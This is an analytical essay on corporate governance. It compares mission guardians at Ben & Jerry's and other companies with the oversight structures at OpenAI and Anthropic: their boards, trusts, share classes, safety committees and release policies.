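The overseers of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had much less power. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors fill nine of the 11 seats on the subsidiary's board and choose their own successors. Under the contract, as Fried and Reiter describe it, the directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of its trademark that would damage the brand. Unilever owned all the shares, controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive, to whom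 every employee ultimately reported.

Unilever and the directors kept their disputes private for two decades, and the directors sometimes won. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected that it would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided that selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with the company's values. The company told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his license, which expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location, so he could not stop selling in the settlements and continue elsewhere. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a line to the public announcement promising to stay in Israel. The directors didn't control the company's website, so they sent their objection to NBC.

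Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license, but the settlement let him keep selling without anyone's consent.

The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds. The two sides soon disagreed over which groups should get the money. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early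 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | Hershey Trust, 2002 | Ben & Jerry's directors, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | About 77% of the company's | About 77% of the company's | Most board seats, but no shares |
| Money | Its own large fund | Its own large fund | Controlled by Unilever |
| Information | Its chair had run the company | Knew the company but misjudged the town | Relied on staff who answered to Unilever |
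| Replacement | Its own candidates for the board | A willing buyer | No other way to sell in Israel alone |
| Who could stop it | Nobody did | The attorney general and a court | Unilever |

### Guardians who answer to no one

Fried and Reiter use the Ben & Jerry's case to argue that overseers can do too much as well as too little. They are concerned with what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of the investors who paid for the company. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests could sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

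Fried and Reiter start from the fact that nobody can measure success at a goal such as benefiting humanity. A company can pay managers for higher profits, and a court can judge whether Hershey's trustees served the school, but nobody can pay guardians according to how much they have helped humanity. If investors can't remove the guardians either, little corrects their mistakes. Guardians may misjudge their own power, or care more about taking a stand than about the result. They can therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter say happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

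The danger grows with time because the founders can't choose the overseers' successors. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors had served quietly on its old board, and few people in 2000 would have expected their successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A structure can work for 20 years and then fail badly when the people and the politics change.

The evidence that the guardians harmed investors is mixed. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the company fought several lawsuits. Unilever also lost almost $10 billion of market value soon after the announcement, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months, when even more other causes could have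 contributed. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever's chief executive left during the dispute, but a Reuters headline they cite links his exit to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is stronger. The ice cream stayed on sale where they had wanted to withdraw it, and its seller no longer depended on them. They did win money for causes they supported, and Zinger did not get the English trademark. The OpenAI case supports the claim less well, because much of the damage there came from the board's defeat.

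The guardians failed at two of the three companies, which is a high rate, but those were the only two failures in roughly 35 years of operation, about 25 of them at Ben & Jerry's. With so few cases, neither figure reliably predicts how often such guardians will fail. Fried and Reiter don't claim that they always fail, and say they don't know whether society is better off with them at OpenAI.

### The more common worry

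Most critics expect mission guardians to do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a note in the Harvard Law Review (2025), concludes that a drift toward profit may be "inevitable". It partly blames employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders". The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that AI companies need so much investment that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

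Investors don't need votes to apply this pressure. Gad Weiss, another legal scholar, points out that venture capital firms pay in stages and can press a company to make safety a lower priority before they release the next payment. Large technology companies can use their partnerships in the same way, and a founder who is hard to replace can resist a focus on safety. Guardians usually have nothing similar to withhold.

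The Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI cases also partly support this view. In both, the guardians acted, but the people with the money, the staff or the trademarks largely got their way. Future guardians who study these cases may well decide to keep quiet. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's current guardians will cause another crisis soon, partly because key engineers could take any blocked project elsewhere.

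The two worries are compatible, because the same overseers can be passive for years and then do something drastic. Suppose they initially see a 2% chance that management is betraying the mission. A betrayal would do 100 units of damage and an open fight to stop it would do 10, so they will fight only if the chance is above 10%. Each year brings an incident that is twice as likely if management is betraying the mission as if it is not.

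| Incidents so far | Chance of betrayal | Worth an open fight costing 10? | Worth a smaller step costing 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | No | No |
| 1 | 4% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 8% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 14% | Yes | Yes |

An outsider would see the guardians ignore two incidents and then react drastically to a third that was no worse. Critics could call them too weak after the second incident and reckless after the third. If the guardians had a less drastic option that would also stop a betrayal, such as an outside review with the power to order changes, they would use it after the first incident.

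The two sides disagree more about what to do. Guardians who are too weak need more protection from investors, whereas investors need a way to remove guardians who are too reckless. Fried and Reiter favor a provision like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of stockholders override its trust, though they concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. Giving guardians smaller powers would help with both problems.

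### When to give way

An overseer should usually let management decide matters outside the overseer's purpose, even when mistakes could be serious and the two have different interests. Fried and Reiter argue that the Ben & Jerry's directors went beyond their purpose, because the company's charter described its mission as "nonpartisan" and the agreement tied changes in the mission to its history. The directors thought the decision fell within their responsibility for the social mission. An overseer in that position could at least ask an outside lawyer or arbitrator whether it has the power to make such a decision before announcing it.

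An overseer can also be right to give way when refusing would probably fail and leave the mission worse off. But always giving way to threats encourages management to make more. It does better to decide in advance which few harms are serious enough to oppose even at the risk of losing, and to prepare to oppose them. The list should include irreversible harms, even if the overseer thinks them unlikely.

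The overseers who prevailed at Novo Nordisk in 2025 and Hershey in 2007 had enough votes that nobody in the company could block them, and they had replacements ready. They could also justify acting by pointing to poor results, which outsiders could check. Market Basket's board was in a similar position in 2025, with majority support from the owners and an executive ready to take over. The Hershey sale shows that overseers with these advantages may still fail if a court or a state official can intervene.

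In all three successes the overseers had a financial interest in the company or the backing of owners who did. These cases are therefore weak evidence that an overseer can make a company give up profit for a mission. The Vermont factory is closer to an example of this, if the directors' account is right. They objected to one plan before Unilever carried it out, and Unilever could drop it without a public defeat.

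## How the current checks at OpenAI and Anthropic measure up

The Novo Nordisk Foundation won its 2025 dispute with Novo Nordisk's board because it had enough votes to elect the board on its own. The overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic have similar formal powers. OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and Anthropic's trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted its company to be more successful, while these two overseers may have to make a company give up revenue for safety.

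### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions in a memorandum. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the main conditions.

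- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model.
- It can halt a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The last condition means that the committee doesn't have to accept a passing score if it distrusts the test.

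Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the conversion and obtained terms that require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. A director who votes to stop a dangerous product therefore has less reason to fear a claim that he neglected the shareholders.

The committee doesn't normally decide whether a model comes out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets out the usual course.

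1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead, whereas a drug trial at a hospital can't start until the ethics committee approves it. The difference matters most when members are short of time, or when each is waiting for someone else to object.

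Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and at the time of the conversion Altman sat on both. If the foundation considered replacing the company's directors, many of the people voting would be deciding on their own seats. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote.

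Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she worries about the directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### Anthropic since its public offering

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest, but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to put the public's interests first. Anthropic created the trust to provide both.

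*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four of them.

Before going public, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven co-founders special voting stock, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising about $79 billion for the company before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before, sets out five classes of stock.

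| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors, and generally nothing else | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
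| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust therefore kept its main power through the offering. But whoever controls the founders' stock controls the three remaining seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that a majority of the founders decides how to cast the 50.1%, so four people can fill those seats. If the founders can't form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

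The trust can be overruled on one of its four board seats, that of the "designated" director. When the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of the employees. The trust can therefore count on only three seats if the committee and the employees oppose it.

The trust can also weaken itself by leaving a seat empty. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that under the company's charter before the offering, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, the board's votes could divide in three ways.

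| State of the board | Directors voting with the trust | Other directors | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's side |
| One of the trust's seats empty | 3 | 3 | Whichever side the chief executive favors |
| The designated director sides with management | 3 | 4 | Management |

Once most of the founders have left, their special stock will disappear and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Stockholders would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors they elect.

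### The stockholders' override

Stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers, who called this provision "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The critic worries that if the required majority is too small, investors could remove the trust whenever it became inconvenient. Fried and Reiter favor the provision as a remedy for investors.

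Anthropic's charter doesn't contain the override. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examined an earlier version, found that the trust's stock would last until the trust agreed to convert it, and loops found much the same in the September 2026 version. So the override must be in the trust agreement. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can elect.

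How dangerous the override is to the trust depends largely on the size of the required majority and whether the founders' special votes count toward it. Suppose the override requires 75% of all votes and the founders' 50.1% counts. Nobody could override the trust against the founders' wishes, because everyone else has only 49.9%, but the founders could override it with about half of the other votes. If the requirement were 85%, they would need about 70% of the other votes.

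If the founders' special votes don't count, public investors could in principle remove the trust even if the founders wanted to keep it. Counting those votes protects the trust from investors acting alone, but the founders and investors could still remove it together. They could easily agree to do so if the trust blocked a profitable product.

### What the overseers learn

Kolter can attend all meetings of OpenAI's board and see the safety information it receives, according to the Associated Press. Since 2024, OpenAI has also promised to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. OpenAI's directors had no such arrangement when ChatGPT came out in 2022.

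These rights still depend on what management includes in its briefings. An observer at a board meeting sees what the directors see. In 2023, OpenAI's directors sat on the company's only board and still learned about important matters late. The letter from the three dismissed safety employees gives the committee an unusual chance to check management's account against someone else's.

Anthropic's trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives two examples: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of a majority of the shares. An earlier charter required five calendar days' notice for share transfers, which is enough time to call a meeting but hardly enough to investigate a complicated deal.

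The trustees have had to rely more on the company's own policy for releases to customers than for transfers. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to a model's capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model that reached a new danger threshold could go ahead. They promised to share the decision and the supporting report with the board and the trust before acting on it. The company can rewrite this policy much more easily than its charter.

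Outsiders learn even less. A month before the offering, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because its rules were undisclosed. It also said the trust could block important decisions. The registration statement describes a narrower power, to elect and remove directors, so the trust presumably has to block decisions through them.

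### Who can judge a safety claim

OpenAI's foundation has the stronger technical expertise. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied how to make AI models misbehave. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. Either could recognize a badly chosen test, which few company directors could do.

Both men have ties to the field they oversee. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, and Christiano used to work at OpenAI. These ties may matter less than how few experts there are. In late 2025 the committee had four members, and the three besides Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the votes belonged to people who shared responsibility for the company's commercial success.

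Anthropic's registration statement says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. After the latest appointment, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organization
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research center
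- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defense and technology

None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, who had, was one of the trust's first members but left to work in government. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

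The trustees' main job is arguably to choose directors, which calls for good judgment about people. Bernanke dealt with large banks in a crisis, and Stubbs is used to deciding whether surprising data are real. That experience may be enough if the directors can judge the technical claims themselves. In October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan knows what a demanding reviewer expects, because Novartis has to prove its products safe before selling them. But neither man is an AI researcher, and a safety committee without one depends heavily on management's specialists.

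Anthropic could quickly move much closer to OpenAI on this point by appointing technical experts to two seats that were empty in late October, one on the trust and one in the trust's part of the board.

### How free they are to object

Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial reasons to defer than OpenAI's foundation does. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The trustees also choose their own successors. Their terms last only one year, but the other trustees decide whether to renew them, so a trustee who annoys the chief executive doesn't need his approval to stay.

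Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Because trustees choose their successors, the founders' influence could outlast the first trustees.

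In August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His colleagues and successors now know that a trustee can move into a senior job at the company, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning shares. Barring trustees from company jobs for two or three years after they leave would remove most of that incentive. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee, and his knowledge of the mission may make him a better executive.

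The nominating committee creates another difficulty. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. The trust's power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of director. Guo and Masulis's results on nominating committees are a reason for concern. Amodei is not the chief executive, but she is his sister and works closely with him.

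At OpenAI, the foundation's financial stake in the company is the larger problem. If blocking a model reduced the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation. Because that money is meant for charity, a director could sincerely regard the loss as harm to the mission. Hershey's trustees were also exposed to a single company's shares, but they oversaw a chocolate business, whereas OpenAI's foundation has to decide how much charitable spending to risk to avoid a possible disaster.

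Kolter is somewhat better placed than his colleagues because he isn't one of the company's directors and so doesn't have to defend its results. Christiano is in a similar position. The two can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board, but if they share a doubt, they can raise it together, so neither has to speak up alone.

### From a right to a workable refusal

OpenAI's committee has a better range of powers than the 2023 board thought it had. It can demand another test, tighter security or a change in procedure before it considers halting a release. It can also halt a release without putting the company or Altman's job at risk.

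But power over releases addresses only part of the danger. Halting a public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a testing environment. The committee's power to change safety procedures is more useful against such dangers, provided the committee acts before the test and knows what management plans to run.

Anthropic's trust has no comparable power of its own. If the trustees believed a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to work through the board.

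1. They would have to learn of the plan and ask the directors they elected to stop it.
2. Those directors would make up their own minds, because they owe their duties to the company and can't simply follow the trust's orders.
3. If a majority agreed, the board could order the chief executive to wait.
4. If they refused, the trust could remove some of them and elect others.
5. If the trust had to replace the designated director, the nominating committee could call for a vote of the employees.

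The last two steps could easily take longer than the time left before a release. The trust's influence therefore depends mainly on choosing cautious directors long before any dispute. It can remove directors who disappoint it, but the model may already be out by then.

It isn't clear that the directors would be asked whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that leaves this decision to the board. Under ordinary company law the board could step in anyway, but it would have to know about the planned release and decide to intervene. The trust could ask the directors to require the safety and risk committee's written approval before any model above a certain danger threshold is released, so that management could no longer treat the committee's silence as consent.

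A public objection is a milder option. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of its annual accounts of progress toward its mission, ends with a commentary by the trust. A regular commentary lets the trustees criticize the company without creating a crisis. It would be more useful if they also controlled its text and publication date, and could issue statements between reports.

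### Whether they could withstand a revolt

Both companies could face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the remaining founders would still control three board seats, and employees might follow the founders elsewhere. Employees also hold the stock with the deciding votes in a dispute over the designated director. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff therefore have a formal say, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they threatened to leave.

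A vote by employees isn't necessarily bad for safety. If most of them thought a director was incompetent, the trustees might be wrong to insist on keeping him. But many employees own shares whose value could fall if the trust's directors stopped a product, so they would also be voting on their own wealth.

After the public offering, as after OpenAI's share sale in 2023, employees who have sold shares have less money at stake in the company but can better afford to quit. The share price now lets everyone see immediately what a refusal costs, but the harm that the refusal prevents may never become visible.

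The founders' votes protect Anthropic from ordinary shareholders who want it to take fewer precautions, which is the company's best argument for them. Its filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and if they remain cautious, investors can't vote them out for it. But the same votes protect the founders if they become less cautious. The trust exists to guard against that possibility, and the founders' control of three seats makes that harder.

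Public benefit status gives directors similar protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic could weigh other interests. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic also has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Such a loose rule would help a board defend a decision to release a product just as much as a decision to stop one.

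Business partners can put pressure on a company without having a vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A long delay to an important model could cause Anthropic to miss such targets. Anthropic can afford to lose some funding, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the offering. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it can't give up revenue for long.

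OpenAI's committee has a possible ally that the old board lacked, California's attorney general. The committee's authority comes partly from an agreement with the attorney general, so management can't simply abolish it after a quarrel. If executives ignored an order to halt a release, the committee could take the matter to the attorney general, who has power over charities. But the attorney general can't make employees stay. In a mass walkout, the foundation would face much the same choice as the directors did in 2023, with far more money at stake.

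### Who chose restraint in 2026

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the offering, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

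These steps were costly for a newly listed company, and they went further than Anthropic had seemed willing to go a month earlier. Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Still, the training delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

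The chief executive announced this restraint as the company's own policy, so it is weak evidence that the trust or the board could stop a management that wanted to speed up again. The trust and the board may have influenced the decision in private, and Amodei may have acted partly because he knew that directors chosen by the trust would support him or ask questions. The structure probably helped in a different way, because shareholders who disliked the delay could not vote him out.

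Anthropic's February 2026 change is a better test because it loosened a limit on management. The company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. This has some force, because a cautious company that falls far behind loses much of its influence over how others build AI. Critics think the change removes the main point of the promise. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety cited the change in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

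When Anthropic made that decision, its policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust. If the company followed this rule, the directors approved the new policy and the trustees had a chance to comment. No trustee or director is known to have objected publicly. They may have found the company's argument convincing, won changes to the draft before the vote, or deferred. Publishing the trust's advice would help outsiders tell which happened.

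The new policy also makes later objections harder. Under a commitment to pause, an overseer could point to a line that management had crossed and ask it to keep its word. Without one, the overseer has to argue each time, against specialists who know far more about the model, that it is dangerous enough to justify stopping.

OpenAI's record is just as hard to interpret. In July 2025, before the conversion, Altman announced that the company would postpone a model with openly available weights to run more safety tests. That announcement also came from management. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain conditions were met. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

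Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the committee could publish each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it required changes, without naming the releases. Outsiders could at least tell from the number of changes whether the committee does more than receive briefings.
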